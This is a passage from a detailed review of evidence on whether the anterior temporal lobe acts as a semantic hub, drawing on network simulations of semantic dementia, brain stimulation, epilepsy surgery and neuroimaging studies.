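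The damaged network made naming errors that patients almost never make. With 10% to 70% of its connections removed, its most common mistake was to give an animal the name of an artefact, or the reverse. Guest and Cooper raised and lowered the activation threshold for counting an output as an answer, but this did not bring the errors closer to the patients'. The network also lost the ability to sort pictures into living and man-made things, an ability that patients keep until late in the disease.

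The network's drawings partly matched those of patients. Errors increased with damage, and drawing from a name was harder than delayed copying, as it is for patients. But over most of the range of damage, the network added more wrong features to artefacts than to animals, while patients do the opposite.

Guest and Cooper doubt that they copied the network incorrectly, because it worked before it was damaged. They suggest that the outcome may depend on the random starting weights or on details of the learning procedure that the 2004 paper did not fully describe. Their training differed from the original in that it ran for 15,000 cycles and changed the weights by smaller amounts. Rogers and colleagues had damaged one trained network many times, which averages out the effect of which connections were randomly removed but does not account for chance in training.

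A damaged hub can therefore produce the errors of semantic dementia, but it does not always do so. This weakens the 2004 explanation more than the case for a hub. The patients still mistook fruit for artefacts, regardless of how a second network behaves, but it is less certain that merging attractors caused those mistakes.

### Sudden damage and slow decay

Herpes encephalitis also damages the ATLs, but it can affect knowledge differently. In *Temporal lobe lesions and semantic impairment*, four survivors of the infection had particular trouble with living things, while six people with semantic dementia had trouble with every category tested. The survivors' pattern is awkward for the theory, because damage to a hub that serves all concepts should not affect mainly animals and plants. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007) addressed this problem in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic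 deficits for living things*, using evidence from both diseases and a neural network.

The damage may be in different places. The four survivors of encephalitis had lost tissue mainly in the inner parts of the ATLs, towards the middle of the brain. Rogers and colleagues had also suggested that damage to the connections between vision and the hub could affect animals most, because animals look alike. Damage to the connections between the hub and regions that control action could similarly affect artefacts most, since people handle many of them in similar ways.

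The two illnesses also progress at different speeds. Encephalitis does its damage quickly and then stops, so survivors can spend years using their remaining tissue to relearn what they lost. A network that lost many connections at once and then resumed training would be in the same position. It could relearn to separate a hammer from a car fairly easily, because they have little in common. Separating a horse from a zebra takes finer adjustments, and the remaining connections might not be able to make them for every animal. In that case, the network would recover its knowledge of artefacts better than its knowledge of living things.

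In semantic dementia, the disease keeps removing connections, including those that support anything the patient has just relearned. Knowledge of artefacts therefore has little chance to recover more than knowledge of living things, and both decline together. If this is right, the gap between the two should be small soon after encephalitis and grow as the person recovers. The explanation assumes that animals have similar representations in the hub, as they did in the 2004 network.

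### Seven designs with equal resources

The 2004 network could not show that a hub is necessary, because it had no other route between pictures and words. Jackson and colleagues therefore compared seven designs that differed only in how their connections were arranged. Each had 60 hidden units and 3,132 trainable connections.

All seven networks learned about the same 16 invented items, each with 12 features in each of three artificial modalities, which could represent words, images and actions. The researchers designed these features to reproduce the problem of the pear. Within any one modality, the strongest pattern of similarity was specific to that modality. The strongest pattern overall ran through all three, but a network could find it only by combining them.

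In one design, the modalities connected directly with one another, as in the distributed-only view. A second gave each pair of modalities its own small hub, and a third had one hub for all three modalities. The other four placed a common hub in a second, deeper layer of hidden units. They differed in whether they also had hubs for pairs of modalities and whether a few shortcut connections ran directly between the modalities and the deep hub.

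To score a design, Jackson and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of items was across all 36 features, and how similar the pair was in the activity of each group of hidden units. The score was the correlation between the two sets of similarities, for whichever group matched best. A high score meant that some group of units represented the pear and the orange as similar, even when the input was only a picture. They trained each design 80 times so that the results did not depend on a single unusually good network.

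Every design learned to produce the right features. The one with direct links learned fastest but had the lowest score. Hubs for pairs of modalities raised the score by about 0.20, and a single common hub raised it by a further 0.16. Direct links are therefore enough to produce correct answers about familiar items, but they are much worse than hubs at capturing how the items are related. Designs with higher scores were also better at extending newly learned facts to other situations.

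Adding hubs for pairs of modalities to a design with a common hub made it worse. The pairwise hubs offered a shorter route between modalities, so the network needed the common hub less during training. This is a problem for theories that the brain has several such "convergence zones", each joining some of the senses.

The scoring method favours hubs to some extent, because it checks each group of units separately for the whole pattern of similarity. A network that spread this pattern over several groups would score lower, even if it contained the same information. This is less of a worry because the same designs also did better on new facts.

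### Keeping the task away from the hub

In a second set of simulations, Jackson and colleagues added semantic control through three control units that signalled which modalities mattered. Input and output could each be in any of the three modalities, which gave nine tasks, comparable to naming a picture or repeating a word. The network had to produce the features the task required and suppress the rest.

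A deep hub had made no difference in the first simulations, but in the later ones it scored about 0.14 higher than a shallow hub. Shortcut connections added about another 0.14, and the deep hub with shortcuts was the best of the seven designs. Adding hubs for pairs of modalities lowered the deep hub's score by about 0.37.

Depth helped because it made the hub's activity depend less on the task. When a hub is close to the modalities, its activity for a pear changes depending on whether the task calls for the pear's name or its colour, which makes it harder to learn what pears have in common with oranges. Jackson and colleagues tested this by connecting the control units to one layer at a time. The score was about 0.3 lower when the units were connected to the deep hub than when they were connected to either of the other layers.

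Deep networks learn slowly at first because the error signal can fade as it passes back through the layers. The shortcuts solved this problem by carrying the signal to the hub more directly. The winning design included only one in 24 of the possible shortcuts, which matters for a brain because long connections take up space and use energy.

These results give a reason for the brain to keep semantic control separate from its store of knowledge. They also predict that control regions should connect mainly with the spokes rather than the hub. Jackson and colleagues note that the central part of the ATL hub has few connections to distant regions, which fits this prediction, but they add that the anatomical evidence is not conclusive.

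They then damaged the winning network in two ways. They removed connections to, from and within the hub to model semantic dementia, and added random noise to the control units to model semantic aphasia, in which a stroke damages the frontal or temporoparietal regions involved in control. They adjusted the damage so that both versions made the same number of errors.

The network left out about the same number of features with either kind of damage, but it added different wrong ones. With a damaged hub, it more often produced features of the right type that belonged to another item. With damaged control, it more often produced features that the task did not require. Patients differ in a similar way. People with semantic dementia may call a zebra a horse, while people with semantic aphasia may call a squirrel "acorn", giving something they know about squirrels instead of the name.

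Context can also come from what a person has just heard or read. Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018), in *Concepts, Control, and Context*, built a hub-and-spoke network with a buffer that lets earlier context influence its current state. They wanted to include abstract words and words whose meaning shifts with context, which a network trained only on separate objects cannot represent.

### Whether the simulations assume the hub

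Some modellers sympathetic to embodied cognition object that simulations of semantic dementia are circular. They say that researchers put the meanings of words in the part of the network that represents the ATL, damage that part, measure how far its activity deteriorates, and then conclude that damage to the ATL destroys meaning.

This criticism is fair for networks in which researchers assign meanings to the hub, but it applies only partly to the 2004 network. Rogers and colleagues let the hidden units develop their own patterns, and mostly judged the network by the names and features it produced in its outer layers. Only the word-picture matching test compared activity in the hub itself. But they made the hub the only route between vision and language, so damage to it was bound to affect both. Jackson and colleagues avoided this problem by including designs without a common hub.

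In 2023, the critics published a network of their own with no assigned place for meaning. Its 12 areas represented parts of the left side of the brain, and its connections followed known anatomy. The critics also avoided backpropagation, because it is doubtful whether the brain has the kind of error signal that method requires. Instead, each connection became stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells at its two ends, much as Wernicke had imagined.

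The critics trained 13 versions of the network on six words for objects and six for actions. For an object word, they activated cells in the areas for hearing, speech and vision together. For an action word, they replaced the vision area with the area for hand movement. Each word came to depend on a set of linked cells spread over many areas. They then disabled cells in the anterior temporal area, or cut its connections, and presented only the sound of each word.

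The most severe damage reduced the number of responding cells by about 48% in the vision and action areas, but by only about 9% in the speech areas. This resembles semantic dementia, in which patients can often repeat a word they no longer understand. The damage affected object words more than action words. Activity also fell in the primary visual area, which was not directly damaged, so a loss of activity in one place does not show that the knowledge was stored there.

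But some of the critics' results also depend on how they designed their network. The anterior temporal area was the only link between vision and the language areas, while information about actions had another route through the frontal lobe, so damage to that area was likely to affect object words more than action words. Because the critics chose the cells for each word at random, no two objects were alike in the way a horse and a zebra are. Their network shows that a person could lose the meanings of words even if the brain has no single store for them, but it does not explain why a patient would draw a duck with four legs.

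## Disrupting the anterior temporal lobe with stimulation

Semantic dementia develops over years and eventually spreads beyond the ATLs. Researchers can avoid both complications by briefly disrupting the ATL in someone without dementia, then comparing what the person can do with and without the disruption.

Stimulation studies test whether the ATL is necessary for general knowledge, which scans of healthy brains cannot show. A region may become active whenever someone names a picture, even if the person could name it just as well without that region. The region is necessary only if performance suffers when it stops working normally. Patients provide this kind of evidence, but their brains have had time to reorganise, and researchers cannot choose which areas the disease damages. *Laterality of anterior temporal lobe repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Woollams, Lindley and colleagues,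 2017) points out that with temporary interference, the experimenter chooses the location and the effect wears off. The experimenter can also disrupt several regions of the same brain in turn.

### How magnetic pulses slow a region

In repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), a researcher holds a coil against the scalp. Each pulse through the coil creates a brief magnetic field, which passes through the skull and produces a small electric current in the cortex below. In most of the ATL experiments, the coil delivers one pulse a second for ten minutes. The region then works less well for about 20 minutes, and participants take the test during that time, with the coil off.

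Researchers set the strength for each person at 120% of the weakest pulse over the motor cortex that activates a hand muscle. They use a brain scan to decide where to place the coil. Woollams and her colleagues chose a point 1 cm behind the tip of the temporal lobe, on its outer side. Pulses there also make muscles in the face and neck contract, which is unpleasant, so people might answer slowly because they are distracted. To check for this, researchers add a task that should not need the ATL. They usually choose one with numbers, which people with semantic dementia still handle well.

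Healthy volunteers seldom make more mistakes after this treatment, but they answer more slowly. Other regions may be compensating. Binney and Lambon Ralph (2015), in *Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS*, combined stimulation of one ATL with brain imaging. Activity fell in the stimulated ATL and in three other semantic regions on the same side, and rose in the opposite ATL. Slower answers therefore show that a region normally contributes to a task, not that the task requires it. Reduced activity in the other three regions may also cause some of the slowing.

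The effect also depends on the pulse rate. *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Jung and Lambon Ralph, 2021) compared one pulse per second with twenty. The slow rate made people worse at judging which category a thing belongs to, and the fast rate made them better.

### Animals, tools and the parietal lobe

Gorana Pobric, Elizabeth Jefferies and Matthew Lambon Ralph applied slow pulses to the left ATL of healthy volunteers in 2007. Binney and colleagues list the tasks as naming pictures, choosing synonyms, and number tests of matched difficulty. The volunteers became slower on the first two but not on the number tests. Naming suffered most when they had to use a specific name, such as "Labrador" instead of "dog", much as people with semantic dementia lose specific names first.

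This result showed that the ATL matters but left open whether the spokes do. Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, therefore compared the effects of stimulating the left ATL and the left inferior parietal lobule in the same nine people. The inferior parietal lobule lies towards the top and back of the brain and holds knowledge of how to handle objects. A third site, at the back of the head, served as a control. In each session, participants named 100 pictures and read aloud 50 six-digit numbers, then did the same with new items after ten minutes of stimulation.

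To compare categories fairly, the researchers selected 35 pairs of living and non-living things, matched for familiarity, visual complexity, and how common their names were. They also selected 16 pairs of man-made objects, each with one object that people often handle and one that they rarely do.

| What participants named | After ATL stimulation | After parietal stimulation | After control stimulation |
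|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | Slower | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Non-living things | Slower | Slower | No reliable change |
| Man-made objects that people handle a lot | Slower | Slower | No reliable change |
| Man-made objects that people handle little | Slower | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Six-digit numbers | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |

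Error rates did not change at any site, probably because the pictures were easy to name.

The hub-and-spoke theory predicts both results, and each is evidence against a different rival theory. Disrupting the ATL slowed the naming of both animals and tools, which should not have happened on the distributed-only view. Disrupting the parietal lobe affected naming only for things that people handle. This should not have happened if the ATL contained the whole concept and the specialised regions merely carried information in and out, because nobody has to move a hand to name a drawing of a hammer. The parietal result therefore suggests that knowing how to hold a hammer is part of the concept.

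Some patients lose mainly one category of knowledge while others lose all categories, and researchers had wondered whether this difference came from differences in testing or from the way damaged brains compensate. In this experiment, Pobric and her colleagues produced both patterns in the same healthy people by moving the stimulation coil.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With nine participants, a t statistic, which compares the average slowing with its variation from person to person, has to exceed about 2.31 to be significant. The four ATL results for separate kinds of object ranged from 2.31 to 2.39, so all four were barely significant. The evidence was stronger for the effect of ATL stimulation on picture naming overall (3.3) and for the two parietal effects (3.1 and 4.2). The difference between living and non-living things also depended significantly on which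 site was stimulated. The paper reports no equivalent test for the difference between objects that people handle a lot and those they handle little, only that the slowing was significant for one kind and not the other.

Pobric and her colleagues go too far in concluding that their findings rule out the other models, because every semantic test in the experiment was a naming test. If the brain assembles concepts without a hub, and the left ATL only finds the words for them, disrupting the left ATL would still slow the naming of both animals and tools. Reading numbers aloud could be unaffected, since it does not require going from a thing to its name.

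### Finding words or understanding things

Some experiments have avoided naming. In another by Pobric and her colleagues, people judged which things belong together, with words in one version and pictures in the other. Woollams and her colleagues summarise the result as slower responses in both versions after stimulation of either ATL. In *Cognitive and Anatomical Underpinnings of the Conceptual Knowledge for Common Objects*, participants matched objects and faces after stimulation of the left temporal pole. How much they slowed down depended on how close in meaning the items were, and they did not get worse in general. Stimulating a region that only finds words should not produce this effect in a matching task, unless people silently name what they see.

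Other results fit the word-finding account better. Woollams and her colleagues stimulated the left and right ATLs of 12 people in sessions at least two weeks apart, and analysed data from 11. Stimulation on the left slowed picture naming, while stimulation on the right had no reliable effect, although the difference between the sides was only marginally significant. Stimulating either side did not affect a task in which people heard a word and chose between two pictures. The researchers argue that this task is easy enough to do with one ATL, and that the left ATL has stronger connections to the regions that produce speech. They point out that stimulating either side does disrupt harder tasks, such as judging synonyms. But judging synonyms also involves words, so the case against the word-finding account depends largely on the picture version of the association test.

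In *The Role of the Anterior Temporal Lobe in Reading*, Arheix-Parras, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the two accounts against each other with a different method, direct-current stimulation. Electrodes on the scalp pass a weak, steady current, which is thought to change how readily neurons fire. Participants received 20 minutes of real current in one session and a sham version in another.

With the electrodes aimed at the outer side of the left ATL, 34 people read aloud regular words such as "cave", irregular ones such as "gym", and made-up ones such as "afoub". After real stimulation, they read irregular words about 20 milliseconds faster than regular ones, but after sham stimulation there was no reliable difference. Stimulation had this effect with rare words but not common ones, and it did not affect the made-up words. Rare, irregular words are also the ones that people with semantic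 dementia misread.

A second group of 39 people, some of whom had also done the reading task, judged whether pictures were plausible, such as one of a parrot with a duck's feet. Stimulating the ATL did not change their speed or accuracy. In a third experiment, 28 other people did the same task after stimulation further back, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet, and they became slower. The picture task can therefore reveal an effect of stimulation, at least in that region. Arheix-Parras and her colleagues propose that the left lateral ATL contains units that link a word's form to its meaning but do not store the meaning.

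They also offer another explanation for the association test results. A person may decide which of two guns goes with a rabbit by reasoning about hunting, perhaps in words, so stimulation might disrupt the reasoning and leave knowledge intact. They admit that their own picture task is new and needs replication.

The missing effect supports only cautious conclusions. The same type of current sped up the reading of irregular words at one site and slowed picture judgements at another, and nobody can yet predict which will happen. The right ATL, which may be more important for pictures, received no stimulation. The pictures may also have been too easy. People with semantic dementia make mistakes when a false animal looks more typical than the real one. But another of the pictures showed an elephant riding a bicycle along a power line, which looks odd even to someone whose knowledge of elephants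 is vague.

### Electrodes on the underside of the lobe

Magnetic pulses applied at the scalp also cannot directly reach the underside of the ATL, where the hub's centre may lie. Stimulating the outer side could therefore miss the hub, or disrupt a neighbouring area that is more involved in processing words. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes implanted on the underside for days before an operation. Doctors pass current through these electrodes to find out which tissue the patient needs for language.

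In *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe*, Shimotake, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) tested six such patients in Kyoto, five with electrodes on the left and one on the right. They passed current for a few seconds at a time while the patient did a task. The crucial area was around the front of the fusiform gyrus, about 4 to 5 cm behind the tip of the lobe, where the current disrupted picture naming, matching a spoken word to a picture, and following spoken commands.

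Japanese kana characters correspond directly to sounds, so a person can read them aloud without understanding them, while reading kanji depends more on knowing the word. Stimulation disrupted kanji reading but left kana reading intact in three patients. In two others, it slightly slowed kana reading at a minority of the electrodes. The patients could evidently still see print and speak during stimulation.

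In two patients the researchers varied the current instead of using the usual high level. Both became slower and less accurate at the highest setting, and naming was impaired more than matching a written word to one of ten pictures. Naming also declines faster than matching in semantic dementia. One patient called a raccoon a koala and a sheep a deer, which are errors typical of semantic dementia. The patients did every task in order of rising current, so tiredness may have added a little to the effect.

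Two more patients chose synonyms and judged which numbers were closest in value. During stimulation, one fell from 100% to 65% correct on synonyms and slowed down on both abstract and concrete words, but stayed as fast and accurate as before on numbers. The other fell from 100% to 40% on naming and became only slightly slower on numbers. Because stimulation also impaired responses to synonyms and spoken commands, the underside of the ATL must do more than recognise objects by sight. Every impaired task involved words, so the experiment shows that the region is necessary for understanding words as well as producing them, but not whether a patient under stimulation could still work out which pictures belong together.

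Current might also travel along nerve fibres to Wernicke's area, further back in the temporal lobe, and cause the disruption there. Shimotake and his colleagues cannot rule this out but think it unlikely. The current is strongest directly under the electrode, and damage to Wernicke's area mainly impairs the processing of speech sounds, which is not what they saw.

Two studies from 2026 used electrodes over a wider area. In *Picture naming*, Mezjan, Rech and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,937 stimulation sites in 66 patients with epilepsy of the left temporal lobe. At 376 of the sites, patients failed to name a drawing. On the underside of the lobe, failures were most likely towards the back of the fusiform gyrus and became less common towards the front. Naming a drawing also requires seeing and recognising it, which may be why failures did not increase towards the ATL. The sites that caused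 failure overlapped strongly with a bundle of fibres carrying visual information forward. There was a second peak about 3.5 cm behind the foremost site that caused a failure, probably close to the peak that Shimotake and his colleagues found. Because the patients only named drawings, the results cannot show whether stimulation stopped them from seeing the object, knowing what it was or finding its name.

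In *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading*, Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2026) asked patients whether a written word stood for something they could directly perceive. Five patients repeated the task with words they had already judged correctly, and received electrical stimulation during a random half of them. Stimulation reduced accuracy at all four sites on the underside of the temporal lobe, with no reliable difference between concrete and abstract words. It also reduced accuracy at three sites in the frontal lobe, where the drop was larger for concrete words.

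Stimulating a shared semantic region should affect performance on both kinds of word, as stimulating the temporal sites did. But stimulation at all of these sites also disrupted reading a story aloud, so the patients may have failed to read the words. Murphy and his colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect, though they note that patients mostly still gave a yes or no answer. The temporal sites were also spread along the lobe, so the study is better evidence about the underside of the lobe as a whole than about the ATL.

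### Cutting the ATL off

Surgeons sometimes have to disconnect the ATL to treat epilepsy. In *Immediate neural impact and incomplete compensation after semantic hub disconnection*, Kocsis, Jenison and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in two awake patients in the minutes before and after a surgeon disconnected the left ATL. The electrodes were in the auditory cortex and the lower frontal lobe, away from the cut. If the rest of the network could function without the ATL, activity in these areas should have stayed the same.

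During the recordings, the patients listened to sentences such as "In New York there's the Central park", in which the last word began with a sound between "p" and "b". Responses in both regions changed immediately, and some of the changes looked like incomplete compensation. Two months later, the patients were worse at combining the sound they heard with what the sentence led them to expect. One relied more on the sentence than before, and the other tended towards "b" even where it made no sense.

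Both patients still scored 98% or more when the last word was unambiguous, and no standard test showed a decline in both. The operation therefore did not produce anything like semantic dementia. The changes in distant regions also do not prove that the ATL stores meaning, since disconnecting any well-connected region might alter activity elsewhere. The recordings are better evidence that the ATL is a well-connected hub than that it is a hub in the sense meant by Patterson, Nestor and Rogers.

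Kocsis, Calmus and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate to longer-term neurophysiological impact of acute neural network disruption*, followed up the first two patients and added a third, who had surgery on the right. Those two were still impaired on the task 6 and 14 months after their operations. The third was unaffected at two months but had changed by eight.

Larger patient groups show a wider range of deficits. In *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018) tested 40 people after removal of part of the left or right ATL. Both groups had trouble with naming, and also with understanding words and recognising objects and famous faces. These deficits are usually mild, which is a problem for a theory that says the region is essential. Hub theorists reply that the other ATL takes over much of the lost function, and that severe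 loss requires damage on both sides, as in semantic dementia.

All the electrode and surgical evidence comes from people whose brains may not be organised in the usual way. Many have had seizures since childhood or adolescence. *Distinctive Structural and Effective Connectivity Changes of Semantic Cognition Network* reports that the ATL no longer acted as the hub of the semantic network in patients with one common form of temporal lobe epilepsy. If knowledge has moved elsewhere, the effects of stimulating or removing the ATL would understate its importance in a healthy brain. If language has shifted within the lobe, a site that matters in a patient might not matter in other people.

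Magnetic stimulation of healthy volunteers partly addresses this worry, since it also slows naming and synonym judgements but not number tasks. The worry is also weaker for the Kyoto patients, because their seizures began outside the front of the fusiform gyrus. The patient whose naming fell to 40% under stimulation, a man of 55 with a slow-growing tumour, had not lived with epilepsy for decades. His only seizure had occurred that same year.

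## What imaging and recordings show about the hub

Magnetic stimulation of the ATL slows healthy people down when they think about meaning, so brain scans should show activity there when people do the same tasks without stimulation. For years most scans showed little or none, and some reviews of language in the brain left the region out. Lambon Ralph argues that these scans are not evidence against the ATL's role in meaning, because the usual methods did not sample the region properly.

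### Why scanners missed the region

Functional MRI detects brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and it needs an even magnetic field. Air and bone affect the field differently, so it becomes uneven near the air-filled spaces in the skull, some of which are close to the ATL. With gradient-echo imaging, the conventional technique, much of the signal from the underside of the ATL disappears, and some of what remains appears in the wrong place.

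Positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer, does not have this problem. According to *Semantic retrieval during overt picture description*, PET studies clearly showed activity in the ATL when people followed or told a story.

Binney and colleagues point to two further causes. A large share of studies scanned only part of the brain and may have missed part of the temporal lobe. Many studies compared a task involving meaning with rest. People resting in a scanner daydream, and daydreaming draws on general knowledge, so subtracting the resting scan can remove the activity the researchers are looking for.

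Researchers have since found ways to recover the signal. Binney and his colleagues used spin-echo imaging, which loses less of it, and corrected the remaining distortion with two short scans taken beforehand. The distortion in these scans ran in opposite directions, so the researchers could calculate where each point belonged and apply the same correction to the main scan. Another method, dual-echo imaging, records two images at each step. It takes the first very early, before the signal from the ATL has faded, and the second later, when the signal from the rest of the brain is at its best.

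### Synonyms and numbers

Using the corrected method, Binney and his colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose which of three words was closest in meaning to another. For "rogue", the choices were "scoundrel", "polka" and "gasket". For comparison, the participants also did a number task like the one in the stimulation experiments. The number task was slightly harder, so extra activity during the word task could not simply reflect extra effort.

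The word task produced more activity in the left ATL, most strongly in the front part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside, and extending to the outer side of the lobe. The lower left frontal lobe, the back of the left middle temporal gyrus and the visual cortex also responded more to words, in the visual cortex perhaps because words take more visual processing than digits. When the researchers used rest as the comparison, the active area in the ATL was smaller, as the daydreaming explanation predicts.

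Patients with semantic dementia had already done the synonym task, so the researchers could compare healthy volunteers' scans with the patients' damage, gyrus by gyrus. Earlier measurements had shown that patients lose the most tissue in the fusiform gyrus (about 42%), followed by the middle and inferior temporal gyri (about 36% together). In the volunteers, only the fusiform and inferior temporal gyri were reliably more active for words than for numbers.

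The match was poorer in the right ATL, where the scans showed no reliable activity at the stimulation site even though stimulating it slows people on this same synonym task. The experiment used only written words, so it could locate a region that processes word meaning but could not show that the region also processes the meaning of pictures or sounds.

### Responding, distinguishing and carrying over

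Papers on the hub often treat three different findings as one. The first is that a region responds to several modalities. The second is that it produces different patterns of activity for different concepts. The third is that a concept produces similar patterns across modalities, for example when someone reads "duck" and when they see a duck.

A region could respond to words, pictures and sounds without holding any information about ducks, for instance if it helped people concentrate on what they were trying to understand. A region could also produce different patterns for pictures of ducks and hammers because it registers their shapes. Carry-over between words and pictures is the best evidence of a shared code, but someone who reads "duck" may picture one, and a visual region would then show the same pattern for both.

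There is good evidence that parts of the ATL respond to several modalities. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* (Murphy, Rueschemeyer and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier comparison of spoken words with pictures. The superior temporal gyrus responded more to spoken words along its whole length, and the fusiform gyrus responded more to pictures. In the inferior temporal gyrus, which lies between them, only the back part was sensitive to modality. The area that responded most evenly to words and pictures is therefore slightly to the side of the fusiform site where Binney and colleagues found the strongest response.

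Researchers look for distinct patterns by training a classifier, a program that learns to tell one pattern of activity from another. Several studies have found patterns in the ATL that distinguish concepts, but each presented its stimuli in only one modality. To test whether these patterns carry over between modalities, researchers train the classifier on one modality and test it on another. Most early attempts did not find carry-over in the ATL.

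One study involved people who spoke Dutch and English. A classifier trained to distinguish "horse" from "duck" in English, using activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, could also distinguish "paard" from "eend" in Dutch. Participants heard the words in both languages, so the study shows transfer between languages but doesn't test transfer between senses.

*Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures* reports that category information carries over between written words and pictures in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. A classifier trained on brain responses to words could identify a picture's category from activity 150 to 430 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A classifier trained on responses to pictures could do the same for words from 225 to 430 milliseconds. The shared activity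 was mainly on the left side of the brain, but this result is better evidence for the timing of the carry-over than for its location.

The broadest search so far provides evidence against the anterior temporal lobes (ATLs) being the hub. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, scanned people as they looked at photographs of complex scenes and read captions. Activity patterns common to the photographs and captions appeared across much of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. They were strongest where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the ATLs were not among the strongest regions.

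Nikolaus and his colleagues see a conflict with the hub-and-spoke theory but note that standard scans like theirs pick up a weak signal from the ATL. Their task may also have spread the shared patterns more widely than usual. People had to compare each item with the one before, and a photograph might follow a caption, so they had a reason to picture what they read and to put what they saw into words.

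### "Loud" and "shiny"

Murphy and her colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of hearing or reading it. They used eight words about sound, such as "loud", eight about sight, such as "shiny", and eight invented words, such as "brodic". Nineteen people heard the words in some blocks and read them in others. Each block contained one kind of word plus one odd item, and people pressed a button when they noticed it. They could not predict whether the odd item would come from the other set or be a word about taste, such as "spicy", so they had to attend to meaning.

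The researchers moved a small sphere through the ATL and trained classifiers on the activity inside it. They trained one classifier to separate words about sound from words about sight when people heard them, then tested it on the same two sets when people read them. They also trained on reading and tested on hearing, and averaged the two results. They trained another classifier to tell hearing from reading using only the invented words, then tested it on real ones.

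The two classifiers relied on different parts of the ATL. Activity at the front of the left middle and inferior temporal gyri distinguished words about sound from words about sight, whether people heard or read them. Activity at the front of the superior temporal gyrus distinguished hearing from reading, whether or not the words meant anything. The overall level of activity also varied with meaning but not with the form of input in the lower region, while the reverse was true in the upper region.

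This experiment used conventional gradient-echo scans, so Murphy and her colleagues checked their signal quality. The signal was weaker in the ATL than in the visual or auditory cortex, but about 86% of the ATL still met the usual standard.

Like the ATL, small areas in the primary visual and auditory cortex showed carry-over, separating the two sets of words across hearing and reading. The theory predicts this for spokes, but it means that carry-over alone cannot identify a hub. The lower ATL stood out because its overall activity did not depend on whether the words were heard or read, while activity in the visual and auditory areas did.

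This evidence is limited. The classifier distinguished one group of eight words from another, which doesn't show whether the region represents "loud" and "noisy" differently. Both forms of input were also verbal. People often sound words out silently as they read, so a region that coded the sound of words and not their meaning might have produced the same result. But if that were the whole explanation, the classifier should have worked well on the superior temporal gyrus, which is closely tied to speech sounds.

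Murphy and her colleagues also compared the upper and lower regions directly and found a very large statistical difference. But they had picked each region because one of the classifiers did well there, so this comparison was bound to come out strongly in their favour.

Resting brain scans of a separate group of 42 people provided more independent support. Activity in the upper region rose and fell with activity in auditory and movement areas. Activity in the lower region rose and fell with that of the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when people are not attending to their surroundings, and with that of other areas involved in meaning.

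### A hub without sharp edges

Results like these led hub theorists to revise the claim that the whole ATL does one job. They now describe it as a graded hub, in which each part's function depends on how closely it is connected to each spoke. Sound reaches the ATL along the top of the temporal lobe, so the upper part is more involved in processing sounds and speech. Vision arrives along the underside and inner side, so those parts are more involved in processing appearance. The transmodal centre lies between these routes, on the lower outer surface, where neither input dominates, and it merges gradually into the areas around it.

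In the rival account, the ATL is a patchwork of separate areas for such things as faces, proper names and social knowledge, with sharp boundaries between them and no hub.

Tracing the brain's nerve connections is one way to choose between these accounts. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* (Bajada, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2019) used tractography, which estimates the course of nerve fibres from the movement of water in the brain. The researchers traced the connections of each point in the temporal lobe in scans from 24 people and calculated how similar every point's connections were to every other's. They then drew a three-dimensional map in which points with similar connections lay close together.

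The points formed one continuous mass, with visual and auditory areas near its edges, apart from the hippocampus, which stretched away from the rest in a tail. A patchwork should have produced separate clumps. The lower part of the ATL was in the middle, which means that its connections differed least, on average, from those of the other areas, as one would expect of a place where routes converge. But a region can have connections close to the average without combining any information, and tractography cannot show what travels along a fibre or in which direction.

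*Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* (Gonzalez Alam, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues, 2026) tested the two accounts with cortical gradients. A cortical gradient places every part of the cortex on a scale, based on which parts are active together at rest. The main gradient runs from areas that handle a single sense or movement to areas that combine many kinds of information. Another runs from areas for hearing and movement to areas for vision.

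The researchers followed a curved line across the ATL, from the upper outer surface, round the underside, to the inner surface. They traced the nerve fibres from each area along the line and noted where on each scale the fibres ended. If the hub is graded, areas in the middle of the line should have the most connections with regions that combine information, and areas at the two ends the fewest. Connections should also shift steadily from hearing to vision between the top of the lobe and the inner side. If the hub is a patchwork, the values should jump up and down along the line.

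The middle of the line did have the strongest connections with combining regions, in both hemispheres. The researchers largely confirmed this in a second sample of 191 people, measuring resting activity instead of fibres. The inner areas fitted the theory less well, since the change there was abrupt and the innermost area had more mixed connections than predicted. The shift from hearing to vision appeared only in the middle of the line, and the second sample did not clearly reproduce it. Gonzalez Alam and colleagues conclude that the ATL is mostly graded, with local exceptions. The evidence for a central zone is therefore stronger than the evidence for smooth change along the whole line.

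Connections can also change with the task. Chiou and Lambon Ralph (2019), in *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components*, used dual-echo imaging to scan 20 people as they decided which of two objects was electrical. Activity in the ATL was more closely linked to activity in regions that deal with actions when the objects belonged together, such as an iron and a shirt, than when they did not, such as an iron and a rolling pin.

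In another task, people decided whether the main item in a photograph was alive. When the item suited its surroundings, like a deer in a meadow, the ATL became more closely linked to a region that deals with places. The match affected performance more in people whose link strengthened more. Chiou and Lambon Ralph estimated that influence ran in both directions but much more strongly from the hub to the spokes. That estimate comes from fitting a model to slow changes in blood flow, so it is less certain than the finding that the link strengthened.

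### A code that changes within a second

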